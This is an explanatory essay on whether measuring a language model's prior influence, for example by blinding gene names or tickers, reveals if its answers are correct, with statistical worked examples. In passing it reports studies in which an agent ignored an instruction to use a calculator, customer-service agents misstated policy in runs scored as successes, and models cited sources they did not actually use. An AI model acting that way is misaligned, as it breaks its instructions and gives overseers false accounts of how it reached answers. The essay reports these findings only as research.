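# Auditability versus accuracy: what measuring a model's prior influence can tell an analyst about correctness

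## What is measured, and what it means for an answer to be right

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting each piece from everything before it. Developers train these models on enormous collections of text, and analysts now give them tables, documents and measurements to rank, classify or summarise. The model's answer draws on both the material in the request and what the model absorbed in training. Researchers have built several tests that estimate how much training influenced the answer. What an analyst can infer from such an estimate about whether the answer is right is a separate and less settled question.

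In *Epistemic Blinding*, Cuccarese (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude a table of 100 genes in colorectal cancer and asked it to pick the 20 best drug targets using only the figures supplied. The gene KRAS ranked first when the table showed gene names, but fifth when codes replaced the names and the figures stayed the same. Claude justified the first-place ranking by citing "proven therapeutic tractability via covalent RAS inhibitors", meaning that drugs against this target already exist, though the table doesn't mention those drugs.

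But they do exist, so the remark is true. First place may well be the better advice, but it is not what the analyst asked for. The gap between first and fifth only suggests that the name changed the output, because Cuccarese ran each cancer type once and these models vary from run to run. It doesn't show which rank is closer to the truth.

### What the model brings and what the analyst supplies

Training sets the values of a model's parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers that turn an input into a prediction. Some of those numbers end up storing facts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, describes a favorite test question about a hacking contest run by the Linux user group at Li's university. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o could confirm that the contest existed but invented the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones. Li then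 asked models of known size 1,400 factual questions, graded by obscurity. The share of correct answers rose with the logarithm of the parameter count, so each tenfold increase in size raised that share by a roughly constant amount. A model has limited room for facts. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) puts capacity at about 3.6 bits per parameter, and a founding year between 1500 and 2025 takes about nine bits. Models learn facts about famous things first, and a much-studied gene influences the weights more than an obscure one.

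The same weights also hold skills such as reading, reasoning and following instructions, which a model needs to interpret a table. The term *model prior*, or *prior*, covers everything in the weights, including these skills, stored facts and general leanings. A prior can be false. *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024) treats whatever a model learned in training as its knowledge, which would include "Paris is the capital of Italy" if the model had learned it.

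*Supplied data* are the table, text or measurements the analyst provides for the task. They meet the prior at every step of the writing. The model computes

P(next piece of text | supplied data, question, answer so far)

and the weights define the function P. What comes out is a single set of probabilities with both influences already blended, so the finished sentence has no tag to show where it came from.

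If a document was in a model's training data, the model can write text that agrees with it without using the copy in the request, and the words may be identical either way. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, looked for a sign of which source the model used by comparing the internal states of nine models with and without the document present. The comparison separated documents that were probably in the training data from newer ones with a score of 0.71 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Features taken from the output text and the word probabilities added almost nothing. The internal signal shows only that the document was in the training data, which makes recall possible but doesn't prove it.

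*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) asked models whether their answers came from a supplied document or from their own knowledge, using questions like the capital of France. Given a document stating that the capital is Paris, the models typically answered "Paris" and named the document as their source. Given an irrelevant document, they answered "Paris" and named their own knowledge. The researchers then altered the saved results of the model's earlier computation, after the answer but before the question about its source. In the main test, removing or replacing the saved results for the document changed none of the reports. Transplanting the results saved while the model processed the question and answer changed every report, although the visible words stayed the same. The report therefore depends on something saved during answering. The experiment could not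 determine whether this information records the source the model used or only that a supporting document was available. How reliable such reports are in ordinary use remains unknown.

Citations have a similar weakness. A model may write an answer it already holds and then cite a document that happens to agree, a pattern that *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls "right for the wrong reason". Khan and Bhuyan (2026) give an example in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. Their model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. When they pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead.

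Citations followed the pasted words for 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 percent of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 2.9 percent on a web-based set. Because the test used a deliberate lure, these rates are better evidence of how weakly a citation can be tied to an answer than of how many everyday citations are false. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three models that other teams had trained further from the same starting point, using a reward for correct answers. Those models were no better at citing the right source, within a margin of about seven percentage points.

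### Three meanings of "right"

An answer is *correct* when it matches the facts the analyst is asking about. It is *grounded* when it follows from the supplied data, whether or not those data are true. It can also be right in the sense that the model followed the analyst's procedure to produce it.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes a test for grounding, which is whether a reader would accept the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source and s the statement. In its example, the source gives George Harrison's birth date as February 1943 and the release of his first solo album as November 1968, so the statement that he was 25 at the time passes. If the source had misprinted his birth year as 1940, "he was 28" would also pass, though it is false. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the quality of the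 source to other checks.

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) uses "faithfulness" for agreement with the source and "factuality" for agreement with world knowledge, but notes that some earlier authors treated the source itself as the fact, which gives the two words the same meaning. In practice, an output can be faithful but not factual, because models are quite good at following a false source. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) reports on models that turned structured facts, some true and some deliberately false, into sentences. The faithfulness score, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell only slightly when the input was false, by 0.049 according to the judge model that the researchers trusted more and by 0.177 according to a second judge model.

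A model that is good at answering from a document is not necessarily good at recalling facts. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored models on answers grounded in a given document and, with different questions, on facts recalled unaided. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9 percent on documents and 30.7 percent on recall, while OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2 and 57.1 percent. Both models are now old, and the difference between a model's two scores means little because the questions differ. But the models rank in opposite order on the two tests, so an analyst who chose between them by recall score would have chosen the one that was worse at answering from documents.

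Procedure is easiest to see when a model violates it and still gets the right answer. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes an agent (a model that acts through software tools) that was told to do arithmetic with a calculator tool. In eleven instances it did the sum in its own text instead, for example writing "$248 + $259 = $507". That sum is right, and a benchmark that checks only the final outcome can still count the run as a success. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) looked for similar violations in simulated airline and shop customer service. Between 27 and 78 percent of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes contained a violation, such as misstating company policy or ignoring what the customer wanted. Another AI model made most of those judgements, so the exact figures are open to argument.

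Measuring a model's prior influence matters in drug research partly because nobody yet knows whether the model's result is correct. Establishing that an untested gene makes a good target takes experiments, and Cuccarese concedes that the study has no ground truth for its novel candidates. An analyst can check at least part of the procedure today. Cuccarese deliberately kept literature-mined links between genes and diseases out of the table because they carry the research community's existing beliefs. A model that recalls those links puts them back. If the analyst then finds that the ranking agrees with a review of the literature, some of that agreement may come from counting the same papers twice. Prior influence can also defeat a search for overlooked targets, since a list of famous genes could be entirely correct but useless for that purpose.

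### Source against correctness

Suppose an analyst gives a model a table of last year's sales growth for ten firms, one of them a household name, and asks which grew fastest. The answer can come from the table or from the model's prior, and it can be right or wrong, which gives four hypothetical cases.

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Driven by the supplied data** | The table is accurate and has a small pump maker on top. The model picks the pump maker. | A clerk typed 41 percent for a paper mill that grew by 4.1. The model picks the paper mill. |
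| **Driven by the prior** | The table has the clerk's error, but the model picks the household name, whose record year filled the business press. It did grow fastest. | The table is accurate and has the pump maker on top. The model picks the household name, whose boom ended years ago. |

Real answers are usually mixtures, but the pure cases show the difficulty clearly. A perfect test of prior influence would flag both answers in the bottom row and neither in the top row, yet one of the flagged answers is correct and one of the unflagged answers is a typing error.

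Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, compiled data for a related table that crosses correctness with whether the model used the appropriate source. Memory was the appropriate source when the model had already answered correctly without a paragraph and was then given an irrelevant one. The paragraph was the appropriate source when the model had failed from memory and was then given a paragraph containing the answer. The researchers used a classifier on the model's internal states to infer which source it drew on. Relying on the irrelevant paragraph raised the error rate by up to about 70 percent, and relying on memory when the paragraph held the answer raised it by about 30 percent. Many errors remained even when the model used the appropriate source.

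The link between source and error is real, but part of it comes from the design, because the inappropriate source had little useful information. But when an analyst has a table of well-known genes, both sources are relevant to the question, and either could be more accurate.

### Ways to measure prior influence, and what Cuccarese claims for one of them

*Prior influence* is how much the prior changes the output, as estimated by some test. One test, *blinding*, replaces names and other identifiers with neutral codes and compares the blinded and unblinded outputs. Another removes some or all of the evidence and checks what the model can still answer. A third changes the evidence, often to its opposite, and checks whether the answer changes to match.

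Windisch (2026), in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, removed and changed evidence in the same 250 published cancer trials, each of which had either met or missed its main goal. Three commercial models read the titles and abstracts and classified 96 to 97 percent of the trials correctly. That score alone could not show that the models relied on the text, because a model that had memorised all 250 results would have done as well. Given only the DOI, the string that identifies a paper online, the models classified 63 to 67 percent correctly, compared with 58.4 percent for always guessing "positive". The small difference might come from recognising the trial, or merely from patterns in the DOI that reveal the journal and year.

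Windisch then reversed the main result in every abstract. The models matched the altered text 96 to 99 percent of the time, so they nearly always followed explicit evidence over whatever they had stored. The answers that matched were grounded in the altered text but false about the actual trials.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) describes a weakness in measuring influence by removing evidence. If a passage supports the answer but the model's weights hold the same fact, deleting the passage may change nothing, so the passage scores as though it were irrelevant. A low score alone therefore cannot show whether the passage was irrelevant or the model already held the fact. Blinding is also incomplete, because a model working from codes still applies general assumptions, such as that a frequently mutated gene is a likely driver of a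 cancer. Comparing the outputs with names and with codes detects only the part of the prior that the names trigger.

Cuccarese claims that blinding provides *auditability*, the analyst's ability to find out which sources an output depended on, but says outright that blinded results need not be more correct than unblinded ones. Priors sometimes inform a ranking, as with the KRAS drugs, and sometimes mislead it by lifting well-studied genes over little-known ones with stronger figures. Cuccarese writes that the analyst "needs to know which situation they are in", which an unblinded analysis alone cannot reveal. Adding the blinded analysis does not reveal it either. Comparing the two rankings can show that a gene's name affected the result, but not whether it improved the result. That depends on which genes really make good targets, and no comparison between two outputs of the same model contains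 that information.

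## Why influence and error are separate quantities

Some simple arithmetic shows why comparing two outputs cannot reveal which is closer to the truth. Suppose an analyst gives a model a firm's accounts and asks by what percentage its sales will grow next year. Let x be the estimate the model would reach from the accounts alone, m the figure it would guess from the firm's name alone, and w the weight of that guess, between 0 and 1. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted average:

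output = w·m + (1 − w)·x

The output equals the reading of the accounts when w = 0 and does not depend on the accounts when w = 1. Nobody can observe x exactly, because a model cannot read accounts without its training. The blinded output is the closest approximation to x.

Subtracting x from the output leaves w·(m − x), so the prior moves the output by

shift = w·|m − x|

The shift increases with the weight of the guess and with its distance from the reading of the accounts, and the formula does not include the firm's actual growth.

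Suppose the accounts point to sales growth of 12 percent, the name suggests 8 percent, and w is 0.5. The output is 10 percent, a shift of 2 points. If sales grow by 10 percent, the accounts alone would have been off by 2 points, and the prior has removed the whole error. If sales grow by 14 percent, the accounts alone would again have been off by 2 points, but the prior has doubled the error to 4. An analyst comparing the outputs before the year is over sees 12 and 10 in both cases. The prior reduces the error if growth is below 11 percent, the midpoint of the two outputs, and increases it if growth is above that.

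Real models' answers sometimes roughly follow this average. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, asked nine models to estimate lengths, positions, distances and durations, and fitted a formula of the same form to the answers. When Llama-4 Maverick estimated the ratio between two lines, its answers leaned toward the middle of the range, as people's do. The prior in these tests came largely from earlier trials in the same session, so the results support the form of the formula more than they support any value of w for priors learned in training.

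Ma and colleagues also scored accuracy separately from how models weighed their sources. GPT-5 Mini estimated distances across a maze almost perfectly from a text description, but when it also received an image, it gave too much weight to the image, which was the less reliable source. They point out that a perfectly accurate model may show no sign of using a prior.

### When the shift is zero

Now suppose the name and the accounts both suggest 12 percent, and w is 0.9. The output is 12 percent and the shift is zero, although the prior carries nine times the weight of the accounts. If the accounts had suggested 20 percent, the output would have been only 12.8. The output matches the accounts here because the prior happens to agree with them, so a shift of zero doesn't prove that the model's answers are grounded.

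A zero shift can mean that the prior has no weight or that it agrees with the data. An analyst can't distinguish the two from one comparison, but can by changing the data. Raising the accounts' figure from 12 to 20 moves the output by 0.8, so the weight of the accounts is 0.8/8, or 0.1. Windisch's reversed abstracts follow the same logic. But even if the analyst knew w exactly, they still wouldn't know next year's sales.

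Psychologists who study how people take advice have run into the same problem. A common measure of the weight a person gives to advice is

(final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

which becomes zero divided by zero when the advice matches the initial estimate and the person sticks with it. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, had 27 students estimate the distances between European capitals, see what they believed was another person's estimate, and then answer again. When the advice was closest to their own figure, within about 5 percent, students kept that figure about 80 percent of the time. Yet close advice raised their confidence the most. It had an effect that the estimates alone didn't show.

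A standard statistical model has the same property. If both the prior and the data have bell-shaped uncertainty, the model weights each in proportion to its precision (one divided by its variance). A weight of 0.9 means the prior is nine times as precise as the data. Combining them gives ten times the precision of the data alone and about a third of the margin of error. The answer stays at 12 but looks far more certain, and an analyst who compared only the answers would miss the change.

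Agreement between prior and data is also weak evidence that either is right. Medical statisticians routinely check whether a trial's early results clash with prior expectations. *bayprior* (2026), which describes software for this purpose, gives a worked example in which 18 of 40 patients respond to a treatment and the check finds "no evidence of prior-data conflict". The check would give the same result if the trial and the earlier studies behind the prior had all enrolled unusually healthy patients. In the sales example, if growth were 14 percent, the estimates from the name and the accounts would both be wrong by 2 points, with a shift of zero.

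Shared errors may even pass more easily than others. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) ran more than ten million trials on twelve models, measuring how probable each model rated an answer before showing it that answer as a suggestion. Models were more likely to adopt suggestions they already rated as probable, including wrong ones. In one of the paper's examples, a faulty calculator reports 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, which is really 127. The report is especially dangerous if the model was already likely to make that mistake. An error in a table could pass in the same way, and hiding the names might change very little because the error matches the prior.

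### When a prior helps on average

A single estimate can be accurate by luck, so it is more useful to ask whether a prior helps when the firm's figures are collected afresh many times. Suppose the readings are unbiased, meaning right on average, but scatter around the truth with variance s². The prior's guess stays at a fixed distance b from the truth.

With the data alone, the average squared error is s². Blending in the prior changes this in two ways. It pulls every estimate off target by w·b, which adds w²b², and it reduces the scatter to (1 − w)²s². The prior therefore helps when

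w²b² + (1 − w)²s² < s²

Subtracting (1 − w)²s² from both sides and dividing by w² gives the break-even condition:

b² < s²(2 − w)/w

The table shows the limit for three weights. The last column uses s = 2 and b = 4 as an example, where using the data alone gives an average squared error of 4.

| Weight of the prior, w | Prior helps if b² is below | Which means b is below | Average squared error if s = 2, b = 4 |
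|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9s² | 3s | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 3s² | 1.73s | 5.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.5s² | 1.22s | 10.4 |

The same guess improves the estimate at a weight of 0.2 and makes it much worse at 0.8. The weight that minimises the average squared error is s²/(s² + b²), which in this case is 4/20, or 0.2. That weight is always above zero, so even a poor guess helps a little if its weight is small enough.

Neath and Langenfeld (2012), in *A Note on the Comparison of the Bayesian and Frequentist Approaches*, review this result, which Samaniego and Reneau published in 1994. They describe the weighted average as a form of shrinkage, which pulls a noisy estimate toward a fixed value, adding some bias but reducing scatter. In their account, a prior makes the estimate worse only when the prior is both "misguided" (far from the truth) and "stubborn" (too heavily weighted).

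In the usual Bayesian calculation, a statistician chooses a variance v to express how uncertain the prior guess is, which gives the prior a weight of s²/(s² + v). This weight is best when v equals b², the actual squared error of the prior guess.

Nobody sets v for a language model, and there is little reason to assume training gets it right. Kawada and Kellis estimated how strongly a model's initial preference between two answers carried over after it saw a suggestion. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, gives a coefficient of 1 on their scale. Nine models doing arithmetic had coefficients between 0.20 and 0.65, so they gave their own initial answers too little weight. These coefficients apply to the logarithm of the odds between answers, so they are not values of w, and arithmetic may be a poor guide to ranking genes or firms. Still, the results suggest that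 a model can err by trusting its prior too little as well as too much.

The break-even condition depends on s and b, neither of which appears in the shift. The shift contains the gap between m and x, which combines the prior's error with the data's. A gap of 4 could come from a bad guess, a bad table, or both.

Statisticians call a large gap of this kind prior-data conflict. Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, say it occurs when a prior puts most of its probability on values that the data make implausible, and they distinguish it from wrong assumptions about how the data arose. Enough data can overcome a conflicting prior but will not correct those assumptions. An analyst who sees a model's output change when the names appear faces the same two possibilities, usually with only one table to tell them apart.

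In *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (2021), Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues offer the closest statistical counterpart to measuring a model's prior influence. They make the prior slightly stronger or weaker and measure how much the result changes, then do the same with the data. If the result responds to both, the prior and the data may be in conflict. If it responds mainly to the prior, the data are probably weak.

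One case study predicts body fat from thirteen measurements, such as age, weight and wrist circumference. Every measurement started with the same prior on its effect, and the check flagged the prior for wrist circumference. Wrists vary so little between people that a prior intended to be mild was strong for this measurement. Correcting the prior moved the estimated effect of wrist size from −1.45 to −1.86.

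Kallioinen and colleagues add that even in that case, changing the original prior might have been wrong if it had rested on real knowledge. Their example of weak data shows why. Suppose earlier research puts the rate of a rare event near 1 in 1,000, and a researcher observes 100 people without finding a case. The data alone would give an estimate of zero. Any sensible estimate will depend largely on the prior, which is appropriate if the earlier research was sound.

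### What a difference between two outputs establishes

Comparing outputs with and without the prior shows the most it could have helped or hurt accuracy. If the prior moved a numerical estimate by 2, it cannot have changed the size of the error by more than 2.

A similar limit applies to lists. Suppose the blinded and unblinded top-20 lists share fifteen items. Those items add the same number of correct answers to both scores. Only the other five on each list can make the scores differ, by at most five correct answers, or 25 percentage points. This limit holds whatever made the lists differ, including random variation between runs.

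The overlap is fifteen items whether those items are all right or all wrong. If they are all right, one list could have 20 correct items and the other 15; if they are all wrong, one could have five and the other none.

Finding out which list is better therefore takes less checking than finding out how accurate either one is. An analyst can compare the lists by checking only the ten items that appear on just one of them, but measuring a list's accuracy requires checking the shared items too. Cuccarese's two lists for glioblastoma, a brain cancer, differed in five places, and each included all three targets of approved drugs. Those three targets must be among the fifteen shared items, so they can't help an analyst choose between the two sets of five.

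Counting correct items also ignores their order. Moving KRAS from fifth to first leaves the count unchanged, but it could easily affect which gene a laboratory tests first.

### Why the prior has no fixed share of an output

Cuccarese describes blinding as a way to measure "how much of an LLM's output came from the supplied data" and how much from memory. That suggests a split, such as 30 percent memory and 70 percent data, but such a split is hard to define even for the simple average. In the first sales example, the prior's share could be its weight (one half), its contribution to the output (4 of the 10 points), or the amount it moves the output (2 points).

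The bigger difficulty arises when a name changes how the model interprets the data. Suppose the accounts show that sales halved after December. When a code replaces the name, that looks like trouble, and the model estimates 12 percent growth from the accounts. The name reveals that the firm sells toys, for which a drop after Christmas is normal, so the estimate from the accounts rises to 16 percent. From the name alone, the model would still predict 8 percent, and that prediction has a weight of 0.5. The unblinded output is 12 percent, the same as the blinded one, because the name's two effects cancel out.

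The credit each effect gets depends on the order of the calculation. Starting from the blinded reading of 12, adding the guess first lowers the output to 10, and the new reading then raises it back to 12. Changing the reading first raises the output to 16, and adding the guess then lowers it by 4. The guess is therefore responsible for a drop of either 2 or 4, and the two outputs give no reason to prefer either figure.

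Many drug names ending in "-mab" belong to monoclonal antibodies, a class of drugs made from proteins. The supplied data contains the suffix, but the model learned its meaning in training. Cuccarese warns that hiding such names destroys legitimate information, and it is hard to say whether that information came from the data or the prior.

Information theory has a vocabulary for this. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) explains that the total information two sources provide about a target doesn't show how much is unique to each, how much they share, and how much is available only from both together. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) uses the same four parts. Applied to supplied data and a prior, they are

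total = unique to the data + unique to the prior + shared + joint

The information is shared when the name and the accounts both indicate 12. The toy firm's December drop is joint information, because interpreting it requires knowing both the figure and the business.

Taking away the prior removes the part unique to it and the joint part, but leaves the shared part, which the data still carry. Taking away the data removes the part unique to the data and the joint part. Together, the two tests count the joint part twice and leave out the shared part, so their results need not add up to the total. These quantities are averages over many cases, and they don't divide up any single answer.

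There is also no single accepted way to calculate the four parts. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) reviews many competing measures. Simpler scores don't require choosing among them because they leave some parts out. *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (2025) rates each step of a model's explanation from −1, where the supplied text dominates, to 1, where stored knowledge dominates. A score of 0 means the two sources are balanced, but the score alone can't show whether they agreed or contributed different information.

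Weights cannot always be read as shares of a whole. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) fits a formula with two evidence weights and a prior whose coefficient stays at one, so the coefficients need not add up to one. Sometimes no fixed weights fit well. Ma and colleagues found that a flexible non-linear method was better than any weighted average at predicting how Llama-4 Maverick combined text and images.

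### What else an analyst needs to know

To judge whether a shift improved an answer, an analyst needs to know how far the prior's guesses have typically been from the truth in this domain and how reliable the data are. In the first sales example, the model's estimate was 12 from the accounts and 8 from the name, and its output was 10. Suppose that in past cases its guesses from names were typically off by 1 and its readings of accounts by 3. The best weight for the prior is then 9/10, which gives an estimate of 8.4, so the shift of 2 toward the prior was too small. If the typical errors were instead 6 for the guesses and 1 for the readings, the best weight would be 1/37 and the estimate 11.9, so the same shift would be far too large.

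This calculation assumes that the prior's errors are independent of the data's. Cuccarese notes that if researchers collected more data on some signals than on others, hiding the names won't correct the imbalance. A prior that comes from the same research may be biased in the same direction as the data. If both are too high by 2, every weighted average of them is too high by 2.

An analyst also has to judge the prior by its record on the same kind of task. Kawada and Kellis found that the weight a model gave its initial answer depended on the particular pairing of model and subject, and that the model's size didn't determine it. A model with an excellent record on targets that already have approved drugs may have memorised them, in which case that record would be little evidence of how accurate its guesses about untested genes are.

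Knowing the quality of the data is not enough by itself, because the same data can help one model and harm another. Kawada and Kellis derive a threshold for this. Let G be the model's accuracy on its own, P₊ its accuracy after seeing a correct suggestion, and P₋ its accuracy after seeing a wrong one. As long as P₊ is larger than P₋, consulting the source helps when the fraction of its suggestions that are correct exceeds

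(G − P₋) / (P₊ − P₋)

Consider a hypothetical model that is right 60 percent of the time unaided, 95 percent after a correct suggestion and 25 percent after a wrong one. Its threshold is 50 percent, meaning that suggestions improve its accuracy only if more than half of them are correct. A stronger model with corresponding rates of 90, 98 and 58 percent has a threshold of 80 percent. A source that is right 70 percent of the time would therefore raise the weaker model's accuracy from 60 to 74 percent and lower the stronger model's from 90 to 86 percent.

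## Experiments that hide names but have no outcome to score

Cuccarese developed the blinding procedure while building a system in which language models search several biological datasets for promising drug targets. The experiments measure only prior influence. They include no record of the model's past errors and no later result to score a ranking against, so an analyst can learn from them only by comparing two outputs.

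### The procedure

An analyst first chooses the columns that identify the items to be ranked, such as the gene symbol or stock ticker. Software then builds a single map from identifiers to neutral codes, so that KRAS might become "Gene 41" in every dataset. This way, the model can still connect a gene's figures across datasets.

Other columns may reveal the identity. Cuccarese's example is a smartphone company worth $3 trillion with operating margins of 30 percent, which can only be Apple. The analyst can rescale such figures, group them into broad bands or drop the column. The analyst then shuffles the rows, because alphabetical order would leave clues to the names and sorting by score would suggest the ranking.

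The model ranks the coded table in one fresh session and the named table in another, with the same instructions. Neither session contains the other's table or answer. This separation is especially important when an AI assistant prepares the files, because the assistant can see the real names. An assistant does this in the add-on that Cuccarese released for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The software then compares the two rankings and restores the names in the coded one so that a biologist can read it.

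Cuccarese recommends all this for ranking and scoring when the data contain useful information, the training text covers some items much more than others, and someone will act on the result. The rule of thumb is to blind the model wherever one would blind a human analyst. Blinding would defeat the purpose of a literature review, where the analyst wants the model's knowledge.

### Four cancers and a stock index

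For the cancer study, Cuccarese gave Claude 100 genes for each of four cancers and asked for the best 20. An earlier stage of the system had used a scoring formula to shortlist those 100. The named and coded lists shared 90, 80, 90 and 75 percent of their genes, and glioblastoma had the lowest overlap. In all, 13 of the 80 places changed, or 16 percent.

Famous genes tended to rise in the ranking when the model saw the names, and obscure genes with strong figures tended to fall. KRAS, one of the most studied genes in cancer research, went from fifth to first in colorectal cancer. PTEN, also heavily studied, ranked higher under its own name, while the little-known DPP8 ranked lower.

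*SciHorizon-GENE* (2026) found that models were substantially more accurate on heavily studied genes than on little-studied ones across three different tasks. This is probably because training text mentions the well-studied genes more often and their names more often hint at what they do. So a fact that a model recalls about KRAS is more likely to be true than one it recalls about DPP8. But a model's inability to recall anything about DPP8 isn't evidence against the gene, and a ranking that rewards genes for their known strengths still penalises it.

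In the second study, Cuccarese asked the model for the 20 most attractive value investments, meaning shares that look cheap for the business behind them, among roughly 500 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The table covered valuation, growth, quality and dividends, all as rescaled values, and the instructions told the model to rank strictly by the data. The two versions of the table differed only in their tickers. Over five runs with different random seeds, the two lists shared an average of 13 companies (range 12 to 14), and the average change in rank was 3.1 places.

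Cuccarese attributes this to brand recognition. The examples are the health insurers Elevance and Cigna, which rose in four of the five runs when the model saw their tickers, and the gas producer Coterra, which fell in three. But a ticker also reveals what a company does. Thin profit margins are normal for health insurers, so a model that recognises an insurer may be right to overlook them. Gas producers often look cheap when gas prices are high and about to fall, so an experienced investor might rank one lower. Adjustments like these would break the instruction to rank strictly by the data, but they might improve the portfolio. Cuccarese makes no claim about which list was the better investment and did not compare either with later returns.

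Cuccarese also found that the shifts grow where the data are ambiguous. Suppose a table's figures justify a score of 80 for one gene and 60 for another. A remembered fact that adds 5 points to the second gene's score doesn't change their order, but it would if the scores were 71 and 70. The finding is consistent with names slightly changing the scores, but random changes of the same size would also mostly reorder near-ties, so an analyst should expect larger shifts in ambiguous data in either case.

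### How much two identical runs would differ

Models usually choose each piece of text partly at random, so Claude can rank the same table differently between runs. Settings meant to remove this randomness don't remove all of it. *MARO* (2026), which tests systems that answer questions about Korean policy reports, generates every result three times because, in earlier work it cites, the remaining variation was enough to change which model performed best. Cuccarese lists this problem among the study's limitations. The study ran each version only once per cancer, so it is unknown how many of the five changes in glioblastoma would have appeared between two runs of the same version.

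Other studies don't make clear what to expect. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) had models score how important various personal attributes are for predicting people's answers to 20 questions, then compared the rankings from independent runs. Average agreement was between 0.25 and 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no agreement. Larger Llama models were generally more consistent, but the largest Qwen model was the least consistent of its family.

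Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, found almost the reverse on a task closer to Cuccarese's. Riasat gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a fixed table of gene statistics and repeated each request ten times. When asked for the top 20 among borderline genes, each model returned the same list every time. But the lists were not right. GPT-5.2's list shared only about five genes with the one produced by a standard statistical program, and Claude's shared none. In a separate test, Claude named 20 genes per run that were not in the table, a failure so complete that it may reflect how the table was given to the model.

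A change of five genes would mean a good deal if Claude were as steady on Cuccarese's tables as the models were on Riasat's. But Cuccarese's task leaves more room for variation, because the models had to weigh several kinds of evidence against one another, while Riasat's had a statistical rule to apply. Stability also depends on the model in ways that are hard to predict. In *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), Qwen varied least between runs but was the least consistent within a run, where a model can rank A above B and B above C but then C above A. LLaMA was the most consistent within a run, yet it varied most between runs on two of the four datasets.

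The baseline therefore has to come from the same model on the same table. An analyst could run each version several times and calculate three averages: the overlap between pairs of named lists, between pairs of coded lists, and between named and coded lists. If the names make no difference, all three should be about equal. The effect of the names beyond chance is then roughly

(named–named overlap + coded–coded overlap) / 2 − named–coded overlap

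Suppose two 20-gene lists share 17 genes on average when both are named or both are coded, but 15 when one is named and the other coded. Chance then accounts for three of the five genes that differ between a named list and a coded one, and the names account for the other two. If two lists from the same version also shared only 15, there would be no sign that the names had changed the selection.

For glioblastoma, Cuccarese reports only one of the three numbers, and it comes from a single pair. In the stock study, though, five runs of each version give ten pairs of named lists and ten pairs of coded lists. That is enough for a baseline, but Cuccarese reports only the overlap between versions. The small spread around 13 shows that this overlap is steady, but not that two named lists would share more than 13.

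Cuccarese argues that companies moving in the same direction across runs are evidence of systematic bias rather than noise. The counts are too small to support this argument strongly. If every company were equally likely to rise or fall in each run, about 19 percent would rise in at least four of five runs. Two lists of 20 with 13 companies in common contain 27 companies, so about five would meet that threshold by chance. The expected number would be lower because some companies don't move, but the evidence from Elevance and Cigna would have been more convincing if Cuccarese had named them in advance. Coterra would fall in three or more of five runs half the time by chance.

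A better test would be to choose a measure of fame beforehand, such as the number of published papers on each gene, and check whether it predicts which genes rise. Random variation should raise famous and obscure genes about equally often, so Cuccarese's report that famous genes tended to rise in both studies is stronger evidence than the number of places that changed.

Replacing gene names with codes might also alter a ranking for reasons unrelated to memory. Riasat compared two wordings of one request, one stressing statistical significance and the other effect size. GPT-5.2's two lists of 20 genes shared about 17, Gemini's shared three, and Claude's were identical. The difference in emphasis may justify some of that change. Still, replacing 100 names with codes changes a lot of text, and a model might respond to how the codes look or to the row order. Rerunning the coded version with different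 codes would show how large that effect is.

### What codes leave in and what they take out

A model can sometimes identify a gene from its figures even when the name is hidden. If a colorectal cancer table showed that nearly half of patients had a mutation in "Gene 41", a model would need few other clues to guess KRAS. It would then use the same prior knowledge in the coded ranking as in the named one, so the two would look alike and an analyst would underestimate the prior's influence. Cuccarese accepts that when the figures are this revealing, blinding reduces the influence of names but does not eliminate it. Finance researchers have measured how often such guesses are correct.

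The text around a table can also reveal its origin. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) hid the gene names in ten questions about biological data and had models answer without seeing the data. On nine of the questions, hiding the names lowered accuracy from 85 to 22 percent for three Claude models and from 85 to 20 percent for two GPT-5.6 models. Guessing among four options would give 25 percent, so hiding the names removed essentially everything the models could recall. On the remaining question, the models recognised the study from its background description and recalled its finding that genes linked to age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease, are active in Müller glia, a type of retinal cell.

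After putting in the codes, the same researchers recalculated the statistic behind each question and confirmed that it still supported the same answer. Cuccarese's ranking tasks have no reference answer, so nobody can use this check to confirm that the coded table is as good a basis for the ranking as the named one.

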